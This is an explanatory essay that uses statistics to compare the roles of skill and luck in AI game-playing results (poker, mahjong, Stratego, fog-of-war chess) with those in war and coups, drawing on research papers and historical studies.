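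Michael Wellman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan who was not involved in the work, called it a notable milestone. The evidence supported the claim that Pluribus beat a group of elite professionals on average. In 2019 it was a plausible guess that Pluribus was better than every human player, given how well related methods had done in two-player poker, but the experiments were too short to establish this.

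### Mahjong over thousands of games

Mahjong programs have had longer tests. In Japanese mahjong, four players draw tiles from a shuffled set and keep most of them hidden, so a program faces chance, hidden information and several opponents, as in poker. Microsoft's program Suphx played more than 5,000 games on the online platform Tenhou, and its developers reported in 2020 that it ranked above 99.99% of the platform's officially ranked players.

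Ranking players by finishing place also limits the effect of luck, because a player can do no worse than last place in any one game. Four equally good players would each average place 2.5, with a standard deviation of 1.12 places per game. The standard error of a player's average is 0.11 places after 100 games and 0.016 after 5,000. An average finish a tenth of a place better than 2.5 would therefore be hard to distinguish from luck after 100 games but easy after 5,000.

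### Language models at the poker table

Several organisers have recently held poker contests between general-purpose language models. In 2025, nine models played five days of no-limit hold'em in the PokerBattle contest. Each started with $100,000 in play money, and the big blind was $20. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament*, OpenAI's o3 won through consistent play. Most of the models played reasonably well but had trouble with bluffing, position and basic arithmetic.

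SweetSoftPillow's *AI Poker Tournament Results* reports that o3 won $36,691 over 3,799 hands, Claude Sonnet 4.5 won $33,641 and Grok won $28,796, while Llama 4 lost its whole bankroll. If results varied as much per hand as they did for Pluribus, the standard deviation was about $10,800 for one model's total and about $15,300 for the gap between two models. First and second place were $3,050 apart, a fifth of $15,300, so two equally good models would finish at least that far apart more than 80% of the time.

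At that rate, o3 would have needed about 260,000 hands for a 95% chance of finishing ahead of Claude. But o3's profit was more than three times the standard deviation of its total, so it was probably better than the average entrant. Wild betting by weaker models would make that less certain.

Two other contests were longer. Vals AI's *Poker Agent* reports 20,000 hands among 17 models at ten-seat tables, or about 11,800 hands per model if all the models played equally often. *Poker Arena* had seven models play 50 sessions of 1,000 hands. The calculations in the table again assume a standard deviation of 8.8 big blinds per hand, and they assume that every model in *Poker Arena* played every hand.

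| Contest | Hands per model | Standard error of a model's average (big blinds per hand) | Gap between two models that equals two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| PokerBattle | 3,799 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| Vals AI | 11,800 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| *Poker Arena* | 50,000 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

Libratus beat top specialists by about 0.15 big blinds per hand. Of these three contests, only *Poker Arena* was long enough to reliably detect a gap of that size. Vals AI rated GPT 5.2 highest but described it as only marginally better than Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, and a difference that small could easily be luck.

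In February 2026, Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, added two-player no-limit hold'em to their Game Arena. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) announced a leaderboard and a three-day tournament for the top eight models. A video title quoted in *Gaming tournament going on between AI versions* (Big Al, 2026) gives the total as 900,000 hands. If that is right and the eight models shared the hands equally, each pair played about 32,000 hands and each model about 225,000. With Libratus's standard deviation of 14 big blinds, the standard error of a model's overall average would be 0.03 big blinds, small enough to distinguish models whose averages differ by a tenth of a big blind.

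A knockout match is a much less reliable way to choose between two such models. The weaker one would win about 41% of 1,000-hand matches.

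## Stratego and fog-of-war chess: hidden information without dice

Poker combines a random deal with hidden cards, so its results can't show how much of the uncertainty comes from each. Stratego and fog-of-war chess have hidden information but no element of chance in their rules. Programs now beat leading human players at both, and the scores show how often the stronger side loses when luck comes only from the players' own guesses and random choices.

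### What the players can see

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on the nearest four rows of a ten-by-ten board. The opponent can see where the pieces stand but not their ranks. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, both players reveal their ranks and the lower one leaves the board, or both do if they are equal. One exception is the Spy, the weakest piece that can move, which captures the strongest, the 10, if the Spy attacks first. A player usually wins by capturing the enemy Flag, which often stands behind immovable Bombs. Attacking an unknown piece is risky, and even a successful attack reveals the attacker's rank to the opponent.

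Fog-of-war chess uses the normal pieces and moves, but players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to. Nobody announces check, so a player may not know that an enemy queen is attacking their king. The game ends when someone captures a king.

### Why the poker methods did not carry over

A hold'em player can have any of 1,326 pairs of cards, few enough for DeepStack and Pluribus to keep a probability for each. A Stratego player can arrange the pieces in more than 10³³ ways, according to *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025). No program could store a probability for each arrangement, let alone plan for all of them.

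In fog-of-war chess, a player can usually narrow the opponent's position down to fewer than a million possibilities. The harder problem is what each player believes about the other's beliefs. Suppose Anna thinks position A is possible. In A, her opponent would think B possible, and in B, Anna would think C possible. Poker solvers generally need to include every position linked this way, which in two-player hold'em means at most about 1.6 million combinations of the two players' cards. In *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, Zhang and Sandholm (2025) calculate that a linked set in fog-of-war chess can exceed 10¹⁸ positions. In one of their examples, two very different positions, each reached after two moves by each side, are nine links apart.

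### DeepNash: no search and no list of guesses

DeepMind's Stratego program, DeepNash, avoided these problems by not searching. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) explains that the program has no separate component for working out what the enemy pieces are. A neural network takes in the board, the ranks each enemy piece could still have and the last 40 moves, and it outputs a probability for every legal move.

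The network learned by self-play, which can cycle between strategies when good play requires a mixed strategy. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins a dollar if the coins match, and the second wins it if they differ. If the first player favours heads, the second learns to play tails, so the first switches to tails, the second switches to heads, and so on.

DeepNash's learning method damps this cycle by charging players for moving away from a reference strategy:

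adjusted reward = reward − η × log(current probability of the move / its probability in the reference strategy)

The number η sets the size of the charge, and each player also receives whatever the other is charged, so the game remains zero-sum. With the charge in place, both players settle on stable strategies. These become the new reference strategies, and the process repeats.

In Perolat and colleagues' example, both reference strategies start by playing heads 99.9% of the time, and η is 0.2. The players settle on heads about 90% and 26% of the time in the first round. Solving the same equations again gives 47% and 39% in the second round and 48% and 50% in the third, close to the equilibrium of 50% each.

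DeepNash could produce billions of different starting arrangements. It usually protected its Flag with Bombs but sometimes didn't, which made the Flag harder to find. It also bluffed. In one game, it chased an 8 with a Scout, one of its weakest pieces, as if the Scout were the 10. The opponent tried to capture the supposed 10 with the Spy and lost the Spy.

In April 2022, DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on the Gravon website, which placed it third in the site's rankings. Sokota and colleagues argue that this was a weak test because most strong players had already left Gravon, and opponents who didn't know they were facing a program had no reason to look for weaknesses it would repeat. Sokota and colleagues built a rival program, but a later result supports their criticism. At the 2023 Stratego World Championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, including losses to most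 of the highest-ranked players who tried it.

### Ataraxos: sampling what the enemy might have

Ataraxos, built by Sokota and colleagues, does search. One of its networks chooses the starting arrangement, and a second chooses moves and estimates the chance of winning. Both learned by self-play. Training began with large changes to the networks and a strong pull towards random play, then reduced both. A third network, the belief network, was then trained on the finished program's games against itself. The pieces' true ranks were recorded in those games, so the network could learn to predict them from what a player would have seen.

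Ataraxos takes about 1.3 seconds to choose each move. It first draws possible sets of enemy ranks from the belief network. It tries each candidate move on the resulting boards and plays on for up to 40 turns, with the move network playing both sides. For each move, it averages the estimated chances of winning from the final positions. It then raises the probabilities of the moves that did well and picks a move at random according to the new probabilities.

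The program's developers measured how much the guesses about hidden pieces helped. The move network alone had an Elo rating of 2095, and adding search raised it to 2218. When they replaced the belief network with guesses that assumed the opponent played at random, the rating was 2148. Better guesses therefore seem to account for more than half of the gain from search. When they let the search depart freely from the move network's probabilities, the rating fell to 1733, because the program relied too heavily on opponents playing as it did.

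According to Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego*, Ataraxos played Pim Niemeijer of the Netherlands, a four-time world champion, in July 2025. Ataraxos won 15 of the 20 games, drew 4 and lost 1. If both players were equally likely to win each decisive game, Ataraxos would win at least 15 of the 16 about once in 3,900 attempts. Niemeijer received $1,000, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. The games were spread over three weeks so he could rest and prepare, and he knew the program would not adapt to him. Ataraxos then won 38 of 40 demonstration games at the 2025 World Championship.

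Training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000 at 2025 prices, compared with an estimated $3 million to $4.5 million for DeepNash. *Nature* published the work on 30 September 2026. *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* (Zewe, 2026) quotes Gabriele Farina, one of Ataraxos's developers, as saying that techniques from poker "definitely could not scale" to Stratego.

### Obscuro: a complete list and a shortened chain

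Zhang and Sandholm's fog-of-war chess program, Obscuro, stores every position consistent with its observations. The list averaged about 17,000 positions in a large sample of games. Obscuro picks a few hundred of these at random and builds a tree of possible continuations. It then searches for an equilibrium using a version of counterfactual regret minimisation, the method behind Libratus. The chess engine Stockfish evaluates the positions at the edge of the tree as if both players could see the whole board.

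Obscuro also limits how many levels of belief it considers. It keeps the positions that a player thinks possible, those the opponent might think possible, and those the opponent might think the player thinks possible, and drops the rest. Zhang and Sandholm acknowledge that a dropped position could sometimes matter, but the shortcut works well in practice.

Obscuro randomizes its moves because an opponent who could predict them all would in effect see the whole board. It randomizes only among its three most likely choices, and only when it calculates that doing so is safe. In 1,000 games, the normal version scored 70% against one that randomized more freely, probably because an approximate solution assigns some probability to bad moves.

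Over two days in August 2024, Obscuro beat the top player on the chess.com fog-of-war ranking 16–4. Two equally good players would finish at least this far apart in about one of every 85 such matches. Obscuro also beat players of varying strength 97–3. Zhang and Sandholm had excluded another 17 games for reasons such as disconnections and opponents clearly losing on purpose. Even if Obscuro had lost all 17, its score would have been 83%.

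Each player in these matches had three minutes for the game plus two seconds per move. This is the usual pace for fog-of-war chess, but it may suit a computer better than a person.

### Luck that the players make themselves

Zhang and Sandholm call fog-of-war chess highly volatile and describe an endgame that amounts to a coin toss. White is slightly behind but knows where every piece is. White sacrifices a rook to draw the black king to a certain square, then attacks the king with a bishop from one of two directions, chosen at random. Black can't see which direction, so White wins immediately half the time. This gamble is probably White's best option against a perfect opponent, but White might do better to play on without the risk against a weak one.

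Even a beginner can occasionally beat Obscuro on the third move. After one pawn move by each side, White moves the queen to a square where it attacks the black king along a diagonal. Black can't see the queen. Obscuro usually guards against this, but occasionally it plays another move and loses its king. Of 10,000 games against itself, ten ended within six moves by each side, all because of a similar surprise queen attack. Zhang and Sandholm think most or all of these games are probably still part of optimal play, since even a good bluff must sometimes fail.

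A weak program can also win at Stratego by gambling. Celsius1.1, one of the bots DeepNash faced, often attacked early with a high-ranking piece. DeepNash won 97.9% of their 800 games, but in most of its few losses the early attack had worked. Perolat and colleagues note that even perfect equilibrium play might not eliminate such losses.

### The chance of winning one game

The table shows each program's estimated chance of winning a single game against similar opponents. The last column is a 95% confidence interval, calculated with Wilson's formula for proportions. Barrage is a short form of Stratego with eight pieces a side.

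| Program and opponents | Games | Wins | Share won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepNash, Gravon players | 50 | 42 | 84% | 71–92% |
| DeepNash, 2023 championship demonstration | 28 | 19 | 68% | 49–82% |
| Ataraxos, Niemeijer | 20 | 15 | 75% | 53–89% |
| Ataraxos, 2025 championship demonstration | 40 | 38 | 95% | 83–99% |
| Ataraxos at Barrage, Niemeijer | 50 | 31 | 62% | 48–74% |
| Obscuro, top-ranked player | 20 | 16 | 80% | 58–92% |
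| Obscuro, other players | 100 | 97 | 97% | 92–99% |

Against Niemeijer at standard Stratego, Ataraxos lost one game, drew four and won the rest. Its estimated chance of losing a game to him is therefore 5%, with an interval of 1% to 24%.

The intervals are wide because the matches were short, and like the earlier estimates, they are calculated as if the games were independent. The results against Niemeijer and the top-ranked chess player show only how the programs did against those two people, and another expert with a different style might do better or worse.

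Even so, the stronger side was much more likely to win a single game than to come out ahead in a short session of poker. Libratus would be ahead after about 54% of 100-hand sessions against the specialists it played. It would need sessions of about 6,400 hands to match Obscuro's 80%, although the interval around that figure corresponds to anything from about 400 to 18,000 hands. A backgammon engine with an assumed 100-point rating lead over a top player would win about 58% of 7-point matches.

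The difference is even larger when the contests take the same amount of time. A fog-of-war game of average length takes at most about ten minutes at the pace of Obscuro's matches. In that time, two poker players at one table might play 11 hands, after which Libratus would have about a 51% chance of being ahead.

### Dice or concealment?

These figures fit the idea that dice and dealt cards make the outcome of a single contest more uncertain than hidden information does. They don't prove it, because Obscuro and Ataraxos may be further ahead of people than Libratus or the backgammon engines are.

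That is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In the data from Duersch and colleagues, even a top-percentile backgammon regular was expected to score only 68.6% against a bottom-percentile one. Obscuro scored 97% against players who were mostly neither champions nor beginners, and Ataraxos scored 95% at a world championship. The comparison is rough because nobody has measured these skill gaps on the same scale.

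Sokota and colleagues used the same techniques to build a program for dou dizhu, a card game in which one player, the landlord, competes against a team of two, and the first player to get rid of all their cards wins for their side. They tested it against PerfectDou, the previous best program, and played each deal twice, with the sides swapped, to reduce the effect of luck. Their program led by an average of 0.199 points per duplicated deal. The standard error was 0.015 over 10,000 duplicated deals, which implies a standard deviation of 1.5 points. By the square-root rule, the program would have about a 55% chance of being ahead after one duplicated deal and would need about 40 for an 80% chance. PerfectDou is a strong program, though, so the gap in skill may be smaller than in the matches against people.

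The Barrage results show that concealment can make upsets common even without dice. Niemeijer also held first place in the Barrage rankings, and he won 14 of the 50 games in the table, or 28%, compared with one in 20 at standard Stratego. Counting draws as half a win, Ataraxos scored 67% against him at Barrage and 85% at the standard game. The difference is about two standard errors, so it is probably not due to luck alone.

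Barrage has a fifth as many pieces as full Stratego, and its games are usually shorter, so a single wrong guess about an enemy piece can do much more damage and leave less time to recover. A full game of Stratego contains many guesses, and good and bad luck partly cancel out, as they do over many hands of poker. In both games, better players can also take fewer large risks. The uncertainty of a result may therefore depend less on whether players roll dice than on how many separate pieces of luck contribute to it and how much the largest one matters, so a game decided by one hidden choice could be as uncertain as a dice roll.

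### When opponents study the program

A program's record against people who are new to it may overstate how well it will do once they have more experience against it. In the computer game StarCraft II, two players build armies on a map that each can see only in part. DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat the professional Grzegorz Komincz 5–0 in December 2018. In a live game the next month, Komincz repeatedly attacked its base with a small force carried by a flying transport. AlphaStar kept pulling its army back to respond, and Komincz won. But he was playing a newer version that could look at only part of the map at a time, as a person does, so his win doesn't show how much he had learned from the first five games.

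Niemeijer had a better opportunity to study Ataraxos at Barrage. Before the 50 games in the table, he had played 50 against a version without search, which beat him 26 to 21, with 3 draws. The version with search used the same starting arrangements and a similar style, so he already knew a lot about it, but he lost the second series by a wider margin. He probably learned something from the first series, but adding search helped Ataraxos more.

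An even longer test comes from Generals.io, a simple online war game in which players see only the area around their own territory. The game generates a new map each time, so chance plays some part. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, report that their program beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. The first player had 256 games to look for a weakness and still won only about one in four.

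## Wars and battles compared with cards and chess

Stratego and Generals.io are simplified versions of war, and people compared war with games long before computers could play any. The best-known comparison comes from Clausewitz, a Prussian general who fought against Napoleon. In *On War*, which his widow published after he died in 1831, he wrote that no human activity is closer to a game of cards (*Kartenspiel*) than war. An older English translation on Bibliomania calls war "of all branches of human activity the most like a gambling game", while Michael Howard and Peter Paret's 1976 translation keeps the reference to cards.

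Clausewitz's reasons for this ranking also separate war from chess, which the sentence doesn't mention. He thought that good and bad luck entered war from the start, so mathematical calculation never had a firm basis. Commanders also had to rely on reports that were often false or contradictory. And plans ran into friction, the many small things that go wrong when an army acts, such as fog hiding the enemy or rain delaying a battalion. "Everything is very simple in War, but the simplest thing is difficult," he wrote. In *Concluding Remarks, Book 1*, he grouped danger, physical exertion, poor information and friction as "general friction".

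Friction has no close equivalent in cards or backgammon. A poker player who decides to raise does raise, and a backgammon player sees the dice before choosing a move, but a general who orders a battalion to arrive by dawn finds out later whether it did. Friction adds luck to the result, but it also gives well-trained armies an advantage, because less goes wrong for them. "Shadows of Uncertainty" (2010), an article on Clausewitz's idea of chance, stresses that chance can create opportunities as well as ruin plans.

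Bronowski (1973), in *The Long Childhood*, the last episode of a television series, recalled asking John von Neumann during the Second World War whether game theory, which von Neumann had done most to found, was about games like chess. Von Neumann said no, because "chess is a well-defined form of computation" in which every position has a right procedure in theory, even if nobody can work it out. He said real life consists of bluffing, small tactics and asking what the other man is going to do.

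In the book of Bronowski's series, von Neumann's question is what the other man will think I mean to do. Such beliefs about beliefs made fog-of-war chess very hard for Obscuro's developers. Today in Science History's *Bluff Quotes* notes that neither man's words are likely to be verbatim, since Bronowski was recalling a conversation from about thirty years earlier. Von Neumann was talking about life in general, not about war.

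Even if he said exactly this, the contrast is too sharp. Von Neumann had proved in 1928 that two-player zero-sum games with a finite number of strategies, including poker, also have a solution. In poker the solution is usually a mixed strategy instead of a single best move. War differs more from chess and poker than they do from each other, because nobody can list all the possible moves or say what each result is worth.

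### Where war fits none of the games

| | Chess | Backgammon | Two-player poker | War |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden information | None | None | The opponent's cards | Enemy plans, strength and morale, and often the state of one's own forces |
| Chance | None in the rules | Dice | Shuffled deck | Weather, accidents, breakdowns |
| Decisions | Typically about 40 a side | Typically 25 to 30 a side | A few per hand, over many hands | Thousands, by many people, though a few may commit most of the army |
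| Starting forces | Equal | Equal | Equal chips, unequal cards | Usually unequal |
| Rules and payoffs | Known and fixed | Known and fixed | Known and fixed | Partly unknown, and liable to change |
| Sides | Two | Two | Two | Two or more, and they can switch |
| Stopping | Resign or agree a draw | Decline a double and lose the current stake | Fold and lose the chips already bet | Surrender or negotiate, if the enemy accepts |

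Of the three games, poker is the closest to war in hidden information and chance. Folding also has a rough counterpart in war, since a government can give way in a dispute before it loses more. But a poker player knows exactly what folding costs and gets new cards a minute later, while a government that gives up a province may never get another chance to win it back.

The unequal start matters because a war's result depends on resources as well as skill. A chess player who begins with an extra queen can beat a better player. Alliances, which poker forbids, also affect a war's result. Italy began the Second World War as Germany's ally and declared war on Germany in 1943.

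War differs most from cards and chess in its payoffs. Biddle (2006) points out in *Military Power* that states define success differently even when they have the same task. Some defenders would accept higher casualties and a longer war to recover all their lost territory, while others would not. Some states would bomb an enemy for months to spare their own ground troops, while others would invade quickly. Both sides can also end a war worse off than when they began. War is therefore not zero-sum, so even with only two sides, playing an equilibrium strategy doesn't guarantee that a player won't lose on average.

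These differences limit what poker programs can do for an army. A solver like the one in Libratus needs a model that lists each side's options, the probabilities of chance events and the value of every outcome. It can then find a strategy that is hard to beat within that model. If the model leaves out something the enemy can do, the strategy may fail, as Claudico's did when the professionals bet amounts its model did not include. Sandholm founded a company, Strategy Robot, to adapt such methods for defence, and Wired reported in January 2019 that the company had won a two-year Pentagon contract worth up to $10 million. The contract shows that the Pentagon was interested, but not that the methods work in war.

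### How often the stronger side wins

A chess player who starts with an extra queen will nearly always beat an equally good opponent. Having more troops, weapons and factories predicts the result of a war much less reliably. Biddle writes that the standard measures of military capability are "no better than coin flips" at predicting military outcomes. Beckley (2010) writes in *Economic Development and Military Effectiveness* that the most widely used measure combines military spending, military personnel, energy consumption, iron and steel production, urban population and total population.

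Sides with very large advantages have won more often. In *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001), Ivan Arreguín-Toft studied about 200 wars between 1800 and 1998 in which one side was at least five times as strong, measured by armed forces and population. The stronger side won 71% of them, but its share of wins fell over time.

| Period | Share of wars won by the much stronger side |
|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 88% |
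| 1850–1899 | 80% |
| 1900–1949 | 65% |
| 1950–1998 | 45% |

Many of these were colonial wars or insurgencies, which Biddle leaves out, so the two studies measure different things. In both, the number of soldiers is a poor predictor of who wins.

The side that starts a war has usually had time to prepare and to judge its chances. Lindley and Schildkraut, in *Is War Rational?*, found that initiators won 55% of 79 large wars between states from 1815 to 1991. They won more than 70% of the wars before 1900, but only 43% of the 47 since 1900 and 33% of the 23 since 1945. The standard error is about 8 percentage points for the wars before 1900 and about 10 for those since 1945, so luck is unlikely to explain the fall. But some of the wars that initiators failed to win were ties, and Lindley and Schildkraut cite the political scientist Virginia Page Fortna, who noted that more wars now end that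 way.

The trend also depends on which wars are counted. Lindley and Schildkraut describe an earlier study by Wang and Ray of more than 100 great-power wars since 1495, in which initiators won 56%, 52% and 53% of wars in the first three centuries, then 74% in the nineteenth and 67% in the twentieth. Great powers seem to have remained fairly good at starting wars they could win, at least compared with states in general.

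Experts have had trouble predicting both who will win a war and how it will unfold. Before the Gulf War of 1991, the US Congress heard estimates of American losses from academics, officials and senior officers, who used computer models, historical comparisons and professional judgment. Biddle reports that the closest estimate was more than twice the actual number and the next best was six times too high. Most were more than ten times too high, and some official projections were over 200 times too high. In 1914, Europeans expected a short war of movement and got nearly four years of trench warfare. In 1940, most German planners expected a long war of attrition in France and the Low Countries, but Germany won quickly.

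### Luck, uncounted skill and different aims

An upset in war may look like luck because analysts have left something out. Nearly all the Gulf War forecasts, for example, were far too high. Luck should have made some too high and others too low, so the pattern suggests that the forecasters shared a mistake about how the two armies would fight.

Biddle thinks force employment has been neglected. The term means the doctrine and tactics with which armies use their troops and weapons. He argues that since 1918 successful armies have survived modern firepower through what he calls the modern system. In this system, soldiers spread out, use cover, move in small independent units and combine different weapons, while commanders keep reserves and defend in depth. Doing this well can keep an army alive long enough to use its numbers, so an army that does it badly may lose despite having more tanks.

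Biddle tested his theory on two operations where material conditions favoured the side he expected to fail. In March 1918, trench warfare should have favoured the defenders, but he expected the German attack, Operation Michael, to succeed because of how the two sides fought. In July 1944, tanks and superior numbers should have favoured the Allied attackers in Operation Goodwood in Normandy, but he expected the German defence to hold. The results fit his theory much better than theories based on technology and numbers. Two cases chosen with hindsight can't prove the theory, and Biddle doesn't claim that they do.

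Biddle also reran a battle on a computer. After American cavalry attacked an Iraqi division at a desert map line called 73 Easting in 1991, researchers recorded the minute-by-minute movements of every tank, truck and infantry team they could trace. Biddle put the battle into Janus, a Defense Department simulation, and changed the technology or the tactics in seven ways. The results supported his emphasis on tactics. Simulating a battle comes closer than history can to replaying a hand with different players, although the results depend on the simulation's assumptions.

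Beckley disagrees about where the skill comes from. In hundreds of battles between 1898 and 1987, he found that soldiers from the more economically developed side consistently outfought their opponents man for man. After he took development into account, culture and education no longer mattered, and democracy seemed to make armies fight worse. Biddle considers economic strength a poor indicator of military power, but he mostly criticises measures of an economy's size, while Beckley's finding concerns how developed it is. On either account, some outcomes that look like luck when only the number of troops is counted are due to differences in their quality.

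Some strong armies also lost because they chose a strategy that suited their opponents. Arreguín-Toft sorted strategies into direct ones, such as conventional attack and defence, and indirect ones, such as guerrilla war. The much stronger side won 76% of wars in which both sides used the same type, but only 37% of those in which they used opposite types.

Other upsets reflect how much each side wanted to win. The United States had far more resources than North Vietnam but much less at stake, and it eventually withdrew. Biddle acknowledges that weak but determined states can defeat strong ones that lack resolve, but he also cites the North Vietnamese of 1965–72 as poorly equipped troops who fought well. It is impossible to tell from the outcome alone whether resolve or skill explains it.

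Lindley and Schildkraut treat a war that its initiator loses as a sign of miscalculation. They acknowledge that a state may sensibly start a war it can't win on the battlefield. Many historians think Anwar Sadat, the president of Egypt, did this in 1973, when he attacked Israel hoping that international pressure would help him recover territory lost in 1967. Lindley and Schildkraut reply that Sadat would have preferred to win outright.

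A gamble that fails is not always a mistake. In backgammon, a player can be right to accept a double even when they will probably lose. Similarly, a government that values a province highly enough, or expects to lose it anyway, could reasonably start a war with a 30% chance of winning. If many governments did this, most of those that start wars would lose, even if every one had estimated its chances correctly.

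The wars that happen are also an unusual sample of disputes, as Biddle points out. When both sides can see who would win, the weaker one may give way without fighting. Suppose that in 60 of 100 disputes, the stronger side is obvious and would win 95% of the time, so the other side backs down. In the other 40, the balance is unclear and the stronger side wins 55% of the time. Historians see only the 40 wars, in which strength predicts the winner barely better than a coin flip. If all 100 disputes had led to war, the stronger side would have won 79. In poker too, the hands that players fold are often the ones with the most predictable results.

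Nobody has measured how much luck remains after allowing for all this. The poker researchers in the first section could average over millions of hands to separate skill from luck, while Lindley and Schildkraut had 79 wars over 176 years, fought by different armies for different reasons. The poor predictions show that people who go to war face a lot of uncertainty, but not that the better army loses as often as the better poker player.

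### War as a random walk

A war usually contains more than one battle, so some of the luck might average out. In *Bargaining and the Nature of War* (2004), Alastair Smith and Allan Stam model war as a random walk, a process that moves one step forwards or backwards at random. Two states divide a fixed number of forts between them. The winner of each battle takes one fort from the loser, and a state that runs out of forts loses the war.

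Suppose each side starts with k forts and the better side has a 55% chance of winning each battle, whatever happened in the others. A side wins the war when it has won k more battles than it has lost. If k is 5, the better side could do this with seven wins and two losses. Any particular order of those results has a probability of 0.55⁷ × 0.45². Reversing every result gives a sequence in which the weaker side wins the war. That sequence has a probability of 0.55² × 0.45⁷, which is (0.45/0.55)⁵ times the first probability.

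Every sequence that wins the war for the better side has a mirror image that loses it, and the ratio between their probabilities is always (0.45/0.55)ᵏ. Therefore:

chance that the better side wins the war = 1 / (1 + (0.45/0.55)ᵏ)

| Net losses that defeat either side (k) | Better side's chance of winning the war | Average number of battles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 1 |
| 5 | 73% | 23 |
| 10 | 88% | 76 |
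| 20 | 98% | 193 |

A small advantage in each battle can become a large advantage in the war, but only if both sides can survive many defeats. For the stronger side to have a 98% chance of winning the war, it has to last an average of 193 battles, all independent and worth the same amount, and few wars come close to that.

Unequal reserves change the result a great deal. If the better side starts with i forts out of a total of N, its chance of winning the war is (1 − rⁱ) / (1 − rᴺ), where r is 0.45/0.55. With ten forts out of 20, it wins 88% of the time. With two out of 20, it wins only 34%. The worse side then wins about two wars out of three, despite having only a 45% chance in each battle, because its opponent is out of forts if it loses the first two.

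In Smith and Stam's full model, the states can also negotiate between battles. They fight because they disagree about who is likely to win, and the battles gradually bring their opinions together. Suppose state A thinks it will win 60% of battles and state B thinks A will win 40%, and each is about as confident as if it had watched ten battles. They then fight 40 battles, and A wins 22. A's estimate falls to (6 + 22)/50, or 56%, and B's estimate of A's chances rises to (4 + 22)/50, or 52%. The gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to four. Once they nearly agree about what more fighting would bring, both can avoid further losses by settling, often long before either has lost its last fort.

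### When the battles are not separate hands

A poker dealer shuffles before every hand, so bad cards in one hand don't carry over to the next. But armies carry the same training, equipment, plans and commanders from one battle to the next, and a serious flaw in any of them affects every battle until someone fixes it.

Suppose one side depends on a new tactic, and nobody can tell before the war whether it works. The side has a 65% chance of winning each battle if the tactic works and a 45% chance if it doesn't. If both possibilities are equally likely, the chance of winning the first battle is still 55%, but the chance of winning the war is very different from before.

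| Net losses that defeat either side (k) | Chance of winning the war, 55% in every battle | Chance of winning the war, 65% or 45% throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 55% |
| 5 | 73% | 61% |
| 10 | 88% | 56% |
| 20 | 98% | 51% |

In the last row, the side almost certainly wins if the tactic works and almost certainly loses if it doesn't. The luck in individual battles has cancelled out, but whether the tactic works is a single coin toss made before the war began, and more battles can't average it out.

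The German attack on France in 1940 shows how closely battles can depend on each other. Biddle counts it as one operation, which he defines as a series of connected battles that follow from a single plan. The Germans sent their main armoured force through the Ardennes while many of the best Allied troops moved into Belgium, and that mismatch affected nearly everything that followed. France signed an armistice about six weeks after the attack began. To count the "hands" in a war, it is probably better to count operations than battles.

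Long wars give armies time to correct such mistakes, much as Libratus repaired its strategy overnight. The armies of 1914 suffered terrible losses when they advanced in the open, and by 1918 the better ones had developed the dispersed tactics that Biddle describes. In the Second World War, the Channel gave Britain time to adapt and the Soviet Union's large territory did the same for it, but France had neither advantage in 1940.

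Decisive battles also reduce how much luck averages out over a war. Suppose that in the war in which each side can absorb 20 net losses, every battle also has a one in ten chance of ending the war at once in favour of its winner. The better side's chance of winning the war falls from 98% to about 55%, because a decisive battle nearly always comes before accumulated losses would have ended the war. The better side is then hardly safer than if it had staked everything on one battle, as coup plotters usually do.

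Commanders who are ahead have good reason to avoid such battles. Winston Churchill wrote that John Jellicoe, who led Britain's main fleet in 1916, was the only man on either side who could lose the war in an afternoon. Jellicoe had more ships than the Germans, and Britain's blockade was working without a battle. At Jutland, he turned his ships away when German destroyers launched torpedoes at them, and the German fleet escaped.

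## Coups and assassination attempts as single tries

People who lead a failed coup seldom get to lead another, but there have been enough attempts to measure how often coups succeed. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) lists 457 attempts, of which 227, or 49.7%, succeeded. About one in five recorded assassination attempts on national leaders killed the target. A success rate near one half does not show that luck decides coups, because the same rate could arise in other ways.

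### Counting coups

The political scientists Powell and Thyne count an event as a coup attempt if soldiers or other members of the state's elite openly and illegally try to remove the country's leader. The attempt succeeds if they hold power for at least seven days, so the Soviet officials who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days in 1991 failed. Popular uprisings, rebellions and foreign invasions don't count, and neither does a leader's seizure of extra powers.

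The two researchers started from 14 earlier lists, which often disagreed. They checked 1,259 alleged coups individually and rejected nearly two-thirds of them.

| Region | Attempts, 1950–2010 | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 169 | 51.5% |
| Americas | 145 | 48.3% |
| Middle East | 72 | 45.8% |
| Asia | 59 | 55.9% |
| Europe | 12 | 33.3% |
| World | 457 | 49.7% |

The differences between regions are no larger than luck would produce if every attempt had the same chance of success.

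Coup attempts were most common in the mid-1960s and have become much rarer since. The success rate fell from about 1980 to about 2000, but 12 of the 18 attempts from 2003 to 2010 succeeded. If each attempt had a 50% chance of success, at least 12 of 18 would succeed about one time in eight, so this is weak evidence of a lasting change.

Powell and Thyne still update their data and have announced substantial revisions. *The Military Junta Obsession* (Sayed, 2026) gives a later world total of 492 attempts, including 220 in Africa, where 109 succeeded. The count probably dates from 2023, since Proto Thema's *A Renewed Wave of Coups in Africa?* (2023) gives about the same African total up to July of that year. If so, the world has had about three attempts a year since 2010, down from seven or eight before then.

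GZERO Media (2023) described coup attempts as less common and less successful than they used to be. The claim about success is doubtful, since Sayed counts at least ten successes and seven failures since 2020. That is a success rate slightly above half, though there are too few attempts to conclude much.

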